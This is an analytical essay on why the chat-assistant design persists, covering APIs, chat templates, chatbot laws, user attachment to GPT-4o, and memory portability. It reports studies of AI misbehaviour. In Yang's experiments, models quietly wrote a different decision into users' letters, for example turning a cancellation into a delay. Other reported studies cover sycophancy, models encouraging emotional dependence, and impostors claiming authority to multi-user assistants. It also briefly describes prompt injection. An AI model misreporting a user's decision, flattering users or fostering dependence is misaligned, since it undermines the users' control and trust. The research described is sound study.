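Removing the old influence completely is harder. talkie performs worse than a model of the same design trained on modern text, even on questions that would have made sense in 1930. The filters also missed some later facts, including the founding of the United Nations.

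Human-likeness may be harder to change than anything the model learned from earlier assistants. Marks and colleagues wrote that they "wouldn't know how to train an AI assistant that's not human-like". If this difficulty comes from training on human text, deleting every trace of ChatGPT from the training data would not help, because novels, letters and forum posts would remain. But the difficulty would then have applied equally to the first assistant, so it would not be a result of path dependence.

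The remark applies to assistants in particular, and it does not report a failed attempt. Marks and colleagues point out that nearly all post-training consists of dialogues between a user and an assistant, which a model can handle easily by imitating a helpful person. The dialogue format may therefore help keep the character human-like. They also recommend writing unfamiliar traits into the training text, such as comfort with having no lasting memory, so they evidently think some departures from human psychology are possible.

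One experiment could help separate these explanations. A developer would pretrain two models on the same text, but leave everything by or about AI assistants out of one version, then try to train both models to adopt the same deliberately unfamiliar character. If the filtered model needed fewer examples to adopt it, past assistants would be part of the obstacle. If both models kept slipping back into human habits, human text would be the more likely cause. If both adopted the character easily and kept it in situations that the training had not covered, post-training would be strong enough to override either influence. The examples and judgements used in this training would have to come from people, or from models trained on the filtered text, to avoid what happened with talkie.

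Each of the main training runs by Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 hours of Nvidia H100 chip time, which a large AI company could easily afford, so failing to run such a test could be a fixable mistake. Results from a small model might not be conclusive, however, because Tice and colleagues cite evidence that the influence of pretraining grows with model size and the amount of data.

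## What has been built around the chat format, and how replaceable it is

An AI company can change its assistant's character largely by changing its own training text. It has less control over what other people have built on the assumption that AI is something people talk to. Some of it would be just as useful with a different design, and some would lose most of its value.

### What would keep its value

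Chips and data centres are the most expensive part of what has been built around chat assistants, and the part that depends least on the chat format. The same hardware can train and run programs that predict protein structures or the weather. Ghosh and colleagues argue that alternatives become harder to access as capital and talent concentrate on chatbots. That is plausible for access to computing power this year, but it doesn't make existing hardware costly to switch, because a firm that gave up on chat assistants could use its chips for something else.

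The table gives a rough ranking, from the most general investments to the most specific.

| Investment | How much would carry over to a design without a conversing assistant | What the change would take |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Nearly all | Nothing specific |
| Base models | Nearly all | New post-training |
| Tool connectors | Most | New rules for when to use each tool |
| Application software | Much of it | Editing and testing code |
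| Benchmarks and safety tests | Some | New measures, and time to learn what they predict |
| Stored conversations and ratings | Little | New examples and judgements, many of them from people |
| Chatbot laws | Depends on the law | New legislation |

A tool connector lets a model use another program, such as a calendar or a database. Many connectors follow a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. These connectors receive requests in a fixed format and return results, and they work the same way whether a request comes from a conversation or a scheduled job.

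Training data is much more specific to the chat format. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most datasets put every instruction under a single user role, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback usually reduces people's preferences to one score. A record of which reply someone preferred is little help in training a system that works in the background and rarely replies.

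### Inside a chat template

A chat template is the rule for adding turn markers to a list of messages. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, gives an example in which the system message tells the model to reply like a pirate and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. If the software leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's question instead of answering it.

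The chat format puts every human under the same role, and it also sets whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's reference pages describe "developer" messages, which replaced "system" messages starting with its o1 model, as instructions the model should follow regardless of what the user sends. OpenAI ranks instructions by the same roles in its published rules for model behavior.

The markers are easy to change. Hugging Face compares two chat models that were made from the same base model, Mistral-7B, but use different markers. Either model would perform far worse with the other's markers, but developers rarely have to think about this, because each model comes with its own template and a standard function applies it. The roles are harder to change, because a new template can't make a model handle a role that wasn't in its training.

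Yang and colleagues studied what happens when several people share one assistant. A template designed for this would give each person a separate role, but the interfaces they used had no such option, so they put everyone's words into one user message and labelled them with names. They tested 26 models this way on three tasks. In the first, a chief executive tells the assistant to halt work on a new product while an engineer tells it to carry on and post updates to a personal blog. In the second, the assistant controls access to a salary database that only some staff may see. In the third, it arranges a meeting.

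The models followed instructions much less reliably when users disagreed. They leaked more private information as conversations went on, and when arranging meetings they were poor at noticing what they still needed to ask.

Ordinary training looks for the reply with the highest single score. Yang and colleagues describe the task with several users as choosing the action *a* that maximises

*w*₁*U*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*a*)

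Here *U*₁(*a*) is how well the action serves the first user and *w*₁ is that user's priority. The action must also follow rules about who can overrule whom and who may see what. With only one user role, a developer has to put much of this information in the text of the conversation, where an impostor can also write. One of the tests included users who falsely claimed authorisation.

No model in the study had separate roles for different people, so we can't tell from the results how much of the trouble came from the template and how much from a lack of training on multi-user situations. Chen and colleagues make the same criticism of templates in their review, but they cite Yang and colleagues for it, so the review is not independent evidence. Still, even a benchmark meant to expose the single-user assumption had to use the single-user format.

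### From completion to chat in four months

OpenAI opened its first programming interface for language models, the Completions API, in June 2020. Developers sent any text and the model continued it. In March 2023 the company added Chat Completions, which takes a list of messages, each labeled with a role. By July, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*, the chat interface accounted for 97 percent of GPT usage through the company's API.

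The 97 percent figure is best read as evidence of where new work was going, not as the share of existing programs that had switched. Chat traffic was about 32 times completion traffic, but enough new programs could have produced that ratio without any old ones switching. The chat interface also arrived with new models, so developers may have wanted the models more than the format.

OpenAI then labelled the old interface "legacy", said that it had no plans to release new models there and gave customers using older models until 4 January 2024 to move. It did this partly because structured prompts often produced better results, and because separating users' text from instructions reduced the risk of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. A replacement for the dialogue format would need its own way of reducing that risk. OpenAI also admitted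 that the new models were too chatty for some purposes, and that customers who had trained models on their own data would find it hard to move.

By 2026 OpenAI was removing its remaining alternatives to ready-made chat models. *Deprecations* scheduled two base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, for shutdown on 28 September and recommended small GPT-5 models instead. OpenAI is also ending self-service fine-tuning, in which customers train a model further on their own examples. New customers lost access in May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

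A developer who wants a model with no assistant character, or with a very different one, will increasingly have to use open models such as OLMo 3. OpenAI's customers are losing the option of such a model because the company withdrew it.

### What came after chat

OpenAI has kept changing its interfaces. According to VentureBeat, it launched the Assistants API in late 2023 and the Responses API in March 2025. It shut down the Assistants API in August 2026 after a year's notice.

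The Responses API replaces the list of messages with a list of items. A message is one kind of item, and others record the model's reasoning, its requests to use a tool and the tool's results. The old list was too simple for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss, use a similar format called Harmony, which has separate channels for analysis, commentary and the final answer. OpenAI warns that the models will not work correctly without it. The sample document in the Harmony instructions begins with the statement that the model is ChatGPT.

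OpenAI's *Changelog* records several larger departures from the chat format in autumn 2026. Developers can send GPT-6 Astra new instructions while it is still working on earlier ones. GPT-Live holds spoken conversations in which both sides can talk at once. The Agents API, which opened for public testing in September, runs agents in sessions that can last across many tasks. Since October, an agent has also been able to schedule its own follow-up work.

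OpenAI's Decisions API, generally available since 22 October, is the furthest from chat. A developer sends text or images with up to 400 questions and receives answers in a fixed form that a program can use directly. OpenAI says it is ten times as fast as the Responses API. It runs on GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI also sells for chat, so an AI company can offer a product without conversation using a model it already has.

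Some changes have been toward chat rather than away from it. ChatGPT used to have a separate workspace for documents and code, called canvas. In May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company dropped canvas from GPT-5.5 and moved writing and coding into the chat replies.

| Layer | What changed | What persisted |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | People can interrupt the assistant, redirect it mid-task or leave it working | Chat is still the main way in, and has absorbed canvas |
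| Dialogue format | Reasoning and tool use have their own items, and "developer" replaced "system" | The user and assistant roles, and the division of work into turns |
| Assistant character | Companies adjust its manner in updates, and developers can design its voice | Models still answer as one named assistant |
| Service | OpenAI added specialised models for biology and computer security, and the Decisions API | Most products still rely on one family of general-purpose models |

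The interface has changed most and the roles least. Even the Agents API organises its history by turns, and customers who run their agents on OpenAI's computers pay for computer time during turns but not between them. OpenAI's migration guide says that simple text messages work unchanged in both Chat Completions and the Responses API. The moves after 2023 took little work partly because each new interface kept the old roles.

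OpenAI still supports Chat Completions. GPT-6.1 Terra, released in October 2026, works with both Chat Completions and the newer Responses API. But OpenAI has reserved some features for the Responses API, including tool use in GPT-6 Astra and monitoring for misaligned behaviour, which can stop a conversation for review. Safety systems like this are also a complementary investment, because a company that adopted a very different design would have to rebuild them or go without.

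### What AI can migrate, and what it can't

Developers no longer have to make all these changes by hand. The *Codex OpenAI Completions → Responses Migration Pack* uses OpenAI's coding agent to find old API calls in a program, edit them, run the tests and submit the changes for approval. Microsoft has a similar guide, in which people step in only if the agent needs help or they prefer to do the work themselves. Most of the changes it lists are new names. For example, the setting that limits the length of a reply changes from "max_tokens" to "max_output_tokens".

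Having an AI agent change a program can cost very little. OpenAI charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written for GPT-6.1 Sol, one of its coding models. If an agent read a program of 100,000 lines, or roughly a million tokens, 20 times and wrote half a million tokens of changes, the bill would be $45. A programmer would still have to check the result, as they would a colleague's work.

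Other companies' software can handle some of the work of changing interfaces. Agno, which makes a toolkit for building agents, switched its default from Chat Completions to the Responses API in April 2026. Its *OpenAI agents now default to the Responses API* (2026) says new agents needed no code changes, but asks some existing users to take action. Competitors also copy the interfaces. Nebius' *Create a response* documents an "OpenAI-compatible" version of the Responses API, so a customer can change vendors without changing much code. This makes customers less dependent on one vendor but spreads the same roles more widely.

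OpenAI's and Microsoft's tools are good evidence about moving between two versions of the chat assistant design, but much weaker evidence about leaving it, because almost everything in the old interface has a counterpart in the new one. There are some gaps. For example, Chat Completions can return several alternative replies to one request, while the Responses API returns only one, so the developer has to either send several requests or do without the alternatives.

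A move away from conversation would involve many more such decisions. Suppose a school uses a tutoring program in which pupils discuss their homework with an assistant. An agent could quickly write a version without the conversation, but somebody would have to decide what pupils should do instead, and teachers would need months to find out whether the pupils were learning.

Safety tests for chat assistants are also hard to replace, although their code is easy to move. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it would close its testing platform at the end of November, which gave customers about six months to take their tests elsewhere. But a test that grades replies to dangerous requests can't be used on a system that doesn't reply. AI could write thousands of new test cases in a day, but researchers would still need experience with the new system to learn whether a good score meant that it was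 safe to use.

Application software therefore seems to do little to lock in the chat design, and less each year. OpenAI promises only six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and less if there is a safety problem, so developers who depend on it already expect to revise their programs regularly. It also advises customers to move one part of a program at a time to the new system and compare the results, much as Google did when it introduced a memory-safe language. This works as long as the old and new systems are both available.

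### Laws written for chatbots

Laws are an investment too, because legislators spend time on them, regulators write detailed rules, and companies build systems to comply. Until recently, little of this work had been done for chatbots. JCOTS's *Snapshot* (2025), a June briefing for Virginia's legislators, described state laws and bills that mostly required companies to tell people when they were dealing with AI. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that twelve US states enacted laws on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026.

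Disclosure rules don't lock in the chat assistant design, and they add little to its cost. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires providers to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A company can comply by adding a line of text. The rule hardly affects a system that nobody could mistake for a person, so it doesn't hinder a less human-like design.

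California goes further, with two laws on companion chatbots. The first, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. In September the governor signed a stricter one for children, SB 1119 (Adam's Law), and most of its duties begin in July 2027. Eichen and Leong explain in *Adam's Law* (2026) that a companion chatbot is a system with a natural language interface that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. They think this will include some general-purpose chatbots, because a product can qualify without being sold as a companion.

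Operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. If they allow children, they must assess the risks before releasing a chatbot, submit to independent audits and turn off long-term memory and notifications by default. Eichen and Leong read the law's definition as one that would exclude a chatbot that could not recall past conversations. The law therefore makes one kind of design more expensive, and companies can avoid the expense by changing the design.

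New York goes further and regulates the assistant's character directly. A law signed in October 2026 bans a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" when a chatbot is talking to someone under 18, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). From January 2027, a chatbot may not flatter a child or suggest that it has emotions or opinions. The state can seek damages or have the chatbot shut down. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A company that wanted to be sure of complying might have to give children a noticeably different assistant.

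In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed rules that fall between these approaches, for AI that imitates a human personality and engages people emotionally. The rules included reminders that the user is talking to a machine and a prompt to take a break after two hours. Like SB 243, which requires break reminders every three hours for children, they allowed the human-like design and tried to limit its effects.

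These laws could also affect companies that only buy chatbots from others. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), a law firm's guide, warns that such companies may face lawsuits and statutory damages even if they know little about how the product works. That gives them a reason to ask their suppliers for a safer design. In the earlier example, where product A's harm to strangers outweighed its extra value to users, users would prefer B if the law made A's seller pay for the harm and the seller passed the cost on to them. But the new state laws mostly protect children who use chatbots, and do little about harm to people who don't use them.

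Some provisions could make a redesign harder. California requires a new risk assessment for a "substantially modified" chatbot, so a company can avoid the work by leaving its product unchanged. This should discourage redesign much less than licensing did for nuclear reactors, because a chatbot's operator does its own assessment, while a utility needed a licence from a regulator that knew one type of reactor best. Definitions also differ between states, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* points out, so a company might have to check an unusual design against each one.

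Legislators have so far revised chatbot laws quickly. Governor Newsom signed the replacement for SB 243's rules on minors eight months after they took effect. That speed came from public alarm over harm to children and had little to do with AI, so a less visible danger might not get the same attention. Legislators also wrote these laws for conversations. A duty to refer a distressed child to a crisis line makes sense for a chatbot, but it gives no guidance on an agent that works overnight with access to someone's bank account.

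## User habits, attachment and stored memory

An AI agent can convert a company's software to a new interface in a day, but the software's users may take much longer to change. Four things could keep them using chat assistants: the habit of asking for things in conversation, the loss of skills they have stopped practising, attachment to a particular character, and the facts an assistant has stored about them.

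### Habit and lost skill

Someone with a strong chat habit opens their usual app and types a question without considering other ways to do the job. Using the same app each time ties them to its vendor, and expecting to ask a question and read an answer ties them to the chat design. Any rival chat assistant would meet that expectation, but an agent that works without being asked would not.

Until August 2025, ChatGPT had a menu of models with names such as GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini. According to *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025), many people stayed with the default, GPT-4o, and so missed a year of improvements. That looks like habit, although some may have found the menu confusing or been happy with the answers. Either way, people who never touch the menu will get whatever model the company puts behind the chat window, so their habit makes the chat window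 much harder to replace than the model.

People can also become dependent on an assistant by losing skills. Someone who lets it write every formal letter may eventually struggle to write one alone. Kim, Lee and colleagues call this "AI lock-in" in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. They argue that it is already happening to individuals and whole countries, and that a service failure or a geopolitical conflict could make it much worse. Because they develop the argument through scenarios, it is better read as a warning than as a measurement of the problem.

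When people lose skills, they come to depend mainly on AI in general rather than on chat assistants. Someone who can no longer write a formal letter needs a system that can, but that system could be a button in a word processor. Lost skills could still make a safety problem harder to fix. An office that couldn't manage without AI for a month would want to keep a flawed assistant running until a replacement was ready, and fewer of its staff would notice the assistant's mistakes.

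### The GPT-4o episode

The best evidence on attachment comes from OpenAI's attempts to retire GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024. The model was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Many people liked its warm, relaxed manner, but it could be too agreeable. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had caused it to flatter users.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The release notes that Willison quotes gave no notice period, and old conversations would open in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the programming interface.

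Users protested at once. In a Reddit question-and-answer session, one wrote that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend", as TechRadar's *'We hear you'* reported. On 8 August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and to watch how many people used it. By 12 August all paying users had it again, and he promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. He also admitted that OpenAI had "underestimated" how much people cared about GPT-4o's qualities (Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*).

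Some of the anger was about the model's performance rather than its character. The software that chose which version of GPT-5 should answer had failed for part of the first day, which made the model seem "way dumber", Altman wrote in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts, from only 381 accounts, written in the first nine days of the protest. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and 13 percent described depending on it, mostly for work. One person who had named the assistant Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." About half of the posts that described the change with words such as "forced" (16 of 31) made demands about users' rights, compared with about 15 percent of the rest. The sample of 31 is small, but it suggests that taking away users' choice caused some of the anger.

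The dispute over GPT-4o continued after OpenAI brought it back. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to a different model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models were now warmer and had more settings for tone, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

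That percentage makes the group look smaller than it was. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February, so 0.1 percent could mean up to about 900,000 people. Only paying users could choose GPT-4o. If about one in twelve users paid, as in December 2026, then roughly 1 percent of those who could choose it did. They also had to select it manually, because ChatGPT used a newer model by default.

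The second protest was larger and achieved much less. Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and posting peaked around the February retirement. OpenAI retired the model after 15 days' notice. About thirty people held a vigil with hundreds of paper cranes outside its San Francisco headquarters, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). By October a petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures. Campaigners had first asked OpenAI to restore GPT-4o, then to publish it so that others could run it, and finally just to promise not to delete it, but OpenAI had not replied.

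Developers will also lose GPT-4o when OpenAI removes it from its programming interface on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). Someone complained on OpenAI's community forum that the company had not given the required notice.

### What the protests changed

The first protest delayed GPT-4o's removal by about six months for paying users, while everyone else lost the model permanently in August. OpenAI could easily restore it that month because it was still running the model for developers. By January, OpenAI knew that few people were choosing GPT-4o, so it was unlikely to lose many customers by ignoring further protest.

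Users were partly objecting to a safety measure. Wu notes that OpenAI had listed less "emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements, at a time of growing concern about chatbots and mental health. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, cites a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its removal. The GPT-4o case fits that warning, but it shows that a determined company can still remove such a model.

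The protests probably had more influence on the models that followed. OpenAI wrote that the feedback "directly shaped" the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than a month after GPT-4o (OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). Users could not keep a particular character, but they pushed the company towards a warmer kind.

Attachment therefore does little to keep people with a vendor that withdraws what they were attached to. Some users posted screenshots of their cancelled subscriptions. Attachment does more to keep the chat assistant design in place, because the protesters were asking for a chat assistant that felt more human. A company that made its assistant much less human-like for safety reasons might lose these customers to a rival with a warmer one.

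However, only 2.3 percent of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28 percent cited the lack of an equivalent. Posts tagged #keep4o are a poor guide to how many people left, since anyone who had happily moved to Claude or Gemini had little reason to write one. Wu also classified the posts with a smaller version of GPT-4o and has not finished checking its accuracy.

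### When a long history outweighs a new request

Attachment ties the user to the assistant, but the assistant's behaviour can also come to depend on their shared history. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026), published in October 2026, showed this in experiments with six models. Each model advised a simulated executive who had removed a senior engineer called Alex. Over ten rounds of conversation, the executive defended the decision, wavered about it or came to regret it. The executive then changed course. After defending the decision or wavering, the executive asked for a message offering Alex the job back, and after regretting it, for a message announcing a search for someone else.

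In a second test, a founder spent ten turns discussing whether to take a company public, decided to stay private, and asked for an email telling the board. Yang ran the first test 45 times and the second 15 times with each model.

| Model | Messages about Alex delivered, of 45 | Delivered messages with unrequested changes | Board emails that stated the founder's decision, of 15 | Board emails that replaced it with a delay, of 15 |
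|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| GLM-5 | 34 | 13 | 7 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 | 29 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 44 | 8 | 1 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4 for the emails) | 45 | 9 | 0 | 13 |

Claude usually held the message back and asked the executive to explain or reconsider, while Kimi more often refused outright. The GPT model always delivered the message about Alex, but in the second test it usually told the board that the founder was pausing the plan rather than dropping it.

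Yang then tested what people do with such a letter, using 360 participants and an assistant whose replies were all scripted. Each participant worked with the assistant on a letter supporting a startup, later decided to withdraw a $10,000 investment and asked for a cancellation letter. When the assistant wrote the cancellation letter, 88 percent sent it. When it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the difference, 75 percent sent that letter. Participants who got the suspension letter did not think the assistant had questioned their decision any more than those who got the cancellation letter did. When the assistant openly resisted, between 47 and 60 percent sent a letter, and all of those letters cancelled the investment.

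Asking someone to reconsider a sudden reversal can be good advice, and the simulated executive had given no reason for the change. Quietly writing a different decision into the letter is much harder to defend. But the participants' own wishes were less settled than the set-up implies. Even among those who received the right letter, 43 percent said at the end that they would rather suspend the investment than cancel it.

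Yang calls this "relational schema lock-in", but starting a new conversation removes it, so it is not lock-in in the economic sense. When five of the models received the request about Alex with no history, they delivered all 130 messages. Yang did not test memory that persists between conversations. If stored memory has the same effect, moving it to a new assistant could transfer the problem too.

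Chen's *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning* (July 2026) reported a related effect in three small open models. Chen measured whether a model's replies encouraged the user to turn to other people or presented the model as the user's only support. One set of conversations began with instructions that encouraged dependence, and another with instructions that set boundaries. Chen then replaced both with the same generic instructions and continued with identical neutral messages. The two sets stayed about 60 points apart on a 100-point scale.

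The gap stopped growing after about six turns. Deleting the turns that had changed the model's stance undid the change, but waiting did not. In conversations mostly about practical tasks, the models showed little sign of encouraging dependence. Chen's scores are reliable only near the two ends of the scale, since human raters hardly agreed on replies in the middle. The experiment involved no real users, so it shows that a model can keep inviting dependence but not that anyone becomes dependent.

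Both effects come from the text of earlier conversations, which a company can shorten, summarise or delete. The effects would be hard to remove only if people valued that history. Some evidently do. Yang found a public report from someone who had put off deleting AI companions after the companions cried and begged.

### Moving chats and memories

An assistant usually stores memories without the user asking it to. *ChatGPT knows everything about its users* (Werdmuller, 2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT had created 96 percent of the stored memories automatically. About 28 percent contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52 percent contained psychological insights about the user. Someone who switches to another company's assistant may have to explain their job, health and family again, which makes it harder to leave.

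Switching between assistants has been getting easier. Most major chatbots let people download their conversations. Google and Meta can import chat files from other services, and Claude can import a summary of what another assistant remembers (Tech and Social Cohesion, *How to Divorce Your Chatbot*, 2026). To create the summary, the user prompts the old assistant to write out everything it has stored, then gives the result to Claude (Rosa Del Mar, *Data Portability And Memory Export Intent*, 2026). This works without the two companies agreeing on a file format.

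People who move to a new service may still want to leave some of their chat history behind. In 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, released an open-source tool called Selective Memory. It reads a file exported from ChatGPT or Claude and uses keywords and patterns to flag conversations that may be sensitive, such as those about health or money. The user decides what to keep or black out and gets a clean file for the new service. The tool runs entirely on the user's computer, but people have to install the programming language Python and review conversations one at a time. The group intended it as an example for AI companies to follow.

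Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia (2026) are more pessimistic in *Memory Belongs to the User*, where they write that memory sits in incompatible formats with "no way to move it" and propose an open standard. The import features show that this claim is overstated, but a summary written by the old assistant may leave things out, and the user has no easy way to check. Vendors could also make leaving harder again. The Bennett School (2025) in Cambridge described AI services as fairly open with personal data so far, but reported concern that commercial incentives would change that. Wu cites research that found switching costs varied substantially among online stockbrokers, so the difficulty of leaving an assistant may depend partly on the vendor.

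When a company retires a model, developers who have to test its replacement can also test a competitor's model. For example, OpenAI will shut down GPT-5.1 in April 2027; the model dates from November 2025. People can also use two or three assistants side by side, which leaves each vendor with only part of their history.

### Why the design can persist when people switch easily

Suppose a person's stored history makes their current assistant worth 5 points more to them. If they can't transfer that history, another AI system has to be more than 5 points better in other respects to be worth switching to.

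Now suppose the person can export the history, but the effort of doing so cancels out 1 point of benefit. A rival chat assistant can use all of the history, so it needs to be only slightly more than 1 point better. A system that doesn't hold conversations might be able to use only 2 of the history's 5 points. The person would lose the other 3 points, plus 1 for the effort of exporting, so that system would have to be more than 4 points better.

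Exporting stored memory makes it easier to move to a rival assistant or to a system with a different design, but it helps the rival assistant much more. Customers could switch vendors every month and still never find it worthwhile to leave the chat assistant design.

The numbers are invented, and 2 points out of 5 may be too low. Claude's import prompt covers personal details, projects, tools, preferences and instructions about the style of replies. Only the last is clearly specific to a system that converses. An agent that booked travel in the background could use personal details such as a user's nut allergy or the dates of their daughter's school holidays. Stored memory therefore seems to give users a real but shrinking reason to stay with their vendor, and a fairly weak reason to stay with the chat assistant design.

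### What people come to expect from AI

Early assistants could also affect what people want from later ones. MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, distinguish an obedient AI, which follows instructions except in rare cases, from an ethical one, which acts on a richer understanding of what is good for the user or society. They argue that the public has no firm expectations yet and will form them from the first AI systems it encounters. Either kind could then become a stable norm.

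Suppose 80 percent of users expect obedience, and some of them leave any assistant that disappoints them. A company selling an ethical assistant would disappoint most users, so it would have a reason to make the assistant more obedient, which would reinforce what people already expect. If 80 percent expected ethical commitments instead, companies would have a reason to make their assistants more ethical. In either case, a company that was the only one to depart from the norm would lose customers, even if most people would have been equally content with the other norm.

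MacAskill and Davidson take seriously the objection that competition will determine AI character regardless of what people encounter first, since companies might all adopt whichever character sells best or let each user choose one. They reply that there will probably be only a few leading companies, with some freedom to differ. Market pressure is also weak on behaviour that matters only in rare situations, such as a constitutional crisis.

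The rapid uptake of chat supports the claim that people's expectations of computers can change quickly, but it counts against the claim that the new expectations will be hard to dislodge. In 2022 most people were used to finding information by typing keywords into a search engine, yet ChatGPT won a mass audience within about a year. Two decades of using search engines did not stop people from trying something new, and expectations formed in a year might disappear just as quickly.

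People could see on the first day that chat was useful, and they could try it without giving up their search engine. A change in the assistant's character might lack both advantages. The benefits of an ethical assistant might show up only in an emergency, while its refusals would annoy people every week. A norm of obedience could therefore last longer than the habit of searching by keyword did.

GPT-4o's users had formed strong expectations in little more than a year. Wu found that in 21 percent of the posts with a specific demand, users opposed changes to the model's behaviour, such as the switching in sensitive conversations, and in 20 percent they asked for more control over which model they used. These demands are closer to the obedient norm, but they came from some of the most committed users, many of whom wanted warmth above all.

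No single norm has taken hold so far. In Yang's test about Alex, GPT-5.5 delivered every message and Claude delivered fewer than one in ten, so people who use both already see instructions handled very differently. MacAskill and Davidson think regulation is more clearly path-dependent than public opinion, and New York has already enacted rules on how chatbots behave toward children.

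## What is known about the safety of the assistant design

Habits, attachment and stored memories make the chat assistant harder to replace, but this matters for safety only if the design has a serious flaw. Some hazards come from the design, such as a chatbot encouraging a lonely person to confide in nobody else, and replacing the chat assistant might prevent them. Replacing it would not prevent hazards that could come from any capable AI model, such as an agent breaking into a computer.

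### Which harms belong to chatbots?

Ghosh and colleagues make the broadest case against the design. They argue that a chatbot gives one fluent answer and hides what it left out, whereas a search engine lists sources. The friendly format discourages people from challenging the answer, so they rely on it too much and lose the habit of weighing evidence. Employers then start to expect workers to use chatbots, which deepens the reliance.

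Ghosh and colleagues based this argument on other people's research and tested none of its steps themselves. Some of the studies they cite are not specifically about chatbots. One study on the loss of skills observed doctors who used AI during colonoscopies. Another found that models from different companies all gave one of two answers when asked for a metaphor for time. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this similarity to shared training data and similar training methods, which would affect any system built on the same models. They also cite research linking heavy use of chatbots for companionship with lower well-being. But people with smaller social networks were more likely to seek that companionship, so loneliness may explain part of the link.

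In an appendix, they rate how strongly nine harms are associated with different kinds of AI:

| Harm | AI in general | Language models in general | Chatbots built on language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of skills | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| False information | Partial | Strong | Strong |
| Loss of users' control and judgement | Partial | Partial | Strong |
| Harm to relationships | Little or none | Partial | Strong |
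| Deepfakes and other new means of abuse | Little or none | Strong | Strong |
| Harm to jobs and the economy | Strong | Partial | Strong |
| Concentration of power | Strong | Partial | Strong |
| Environmental damage | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Answers that are hard to check or contest | Strong | Strong | Strong |

They rate chatbots built on language models as the only kind strongly associated with all nine. But they also rate seven of the nine as strongly associated with language models in general, AI in general or both, so only loss of control and harm to relationships are distinctive of chatbots in their ratings.

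Even where Ghosh and colleagues blame conversation directly, their evidence is mixed. They argue that chatbots have made it easy to produce fake nude images of real people, but their examples include websites where the user only has to upload a photograph. They also cite an estimate that American data centres cost the public $6.7 billion in health damage in 2023. Data centres have many uses besides running chatbots, and an agent that works for hours may need more computing power than a short chat. They acknowledge that conversation helps some people, including language learners and people with certain disabilities.

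### Flattery that users like

The best evidence that chat assistants harm people's judgement concerns flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared 11 leading models with human advisers. The models affirmed users' actions 50 percent more often than the advisers did, and did so even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone.

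Two experiments with 1,604 participants tested the effects of flattery by AI models. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model. Flattery made participants less inclined to act for other people's benefit, yet they rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

Competition won't reliably stop assistants from flattering users. When an assistant flatters a user about a quarrel, some of the harm falls on the other person, who didn't choose the assistant. Companies that train on users' ratings may also make the flattery worse without intending to.

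Researchers generally trace flattery to post-training on human feedback, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), though it also appears in models trained with feedback based on written principles. The paper cites research in which the loss of accuracy caused by flattery compounded over several turns, so long conversations may add to the problem. A tool that returned only a number or a category would have less room for praise. But any system trained to win people's approval, including an agent reporting on its own work, could learn to tell them what they want to hear. A company can also reduce flattery without abandoning the chat assistant, as OpenAI did when it withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025.

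### Harm to vulnerable users

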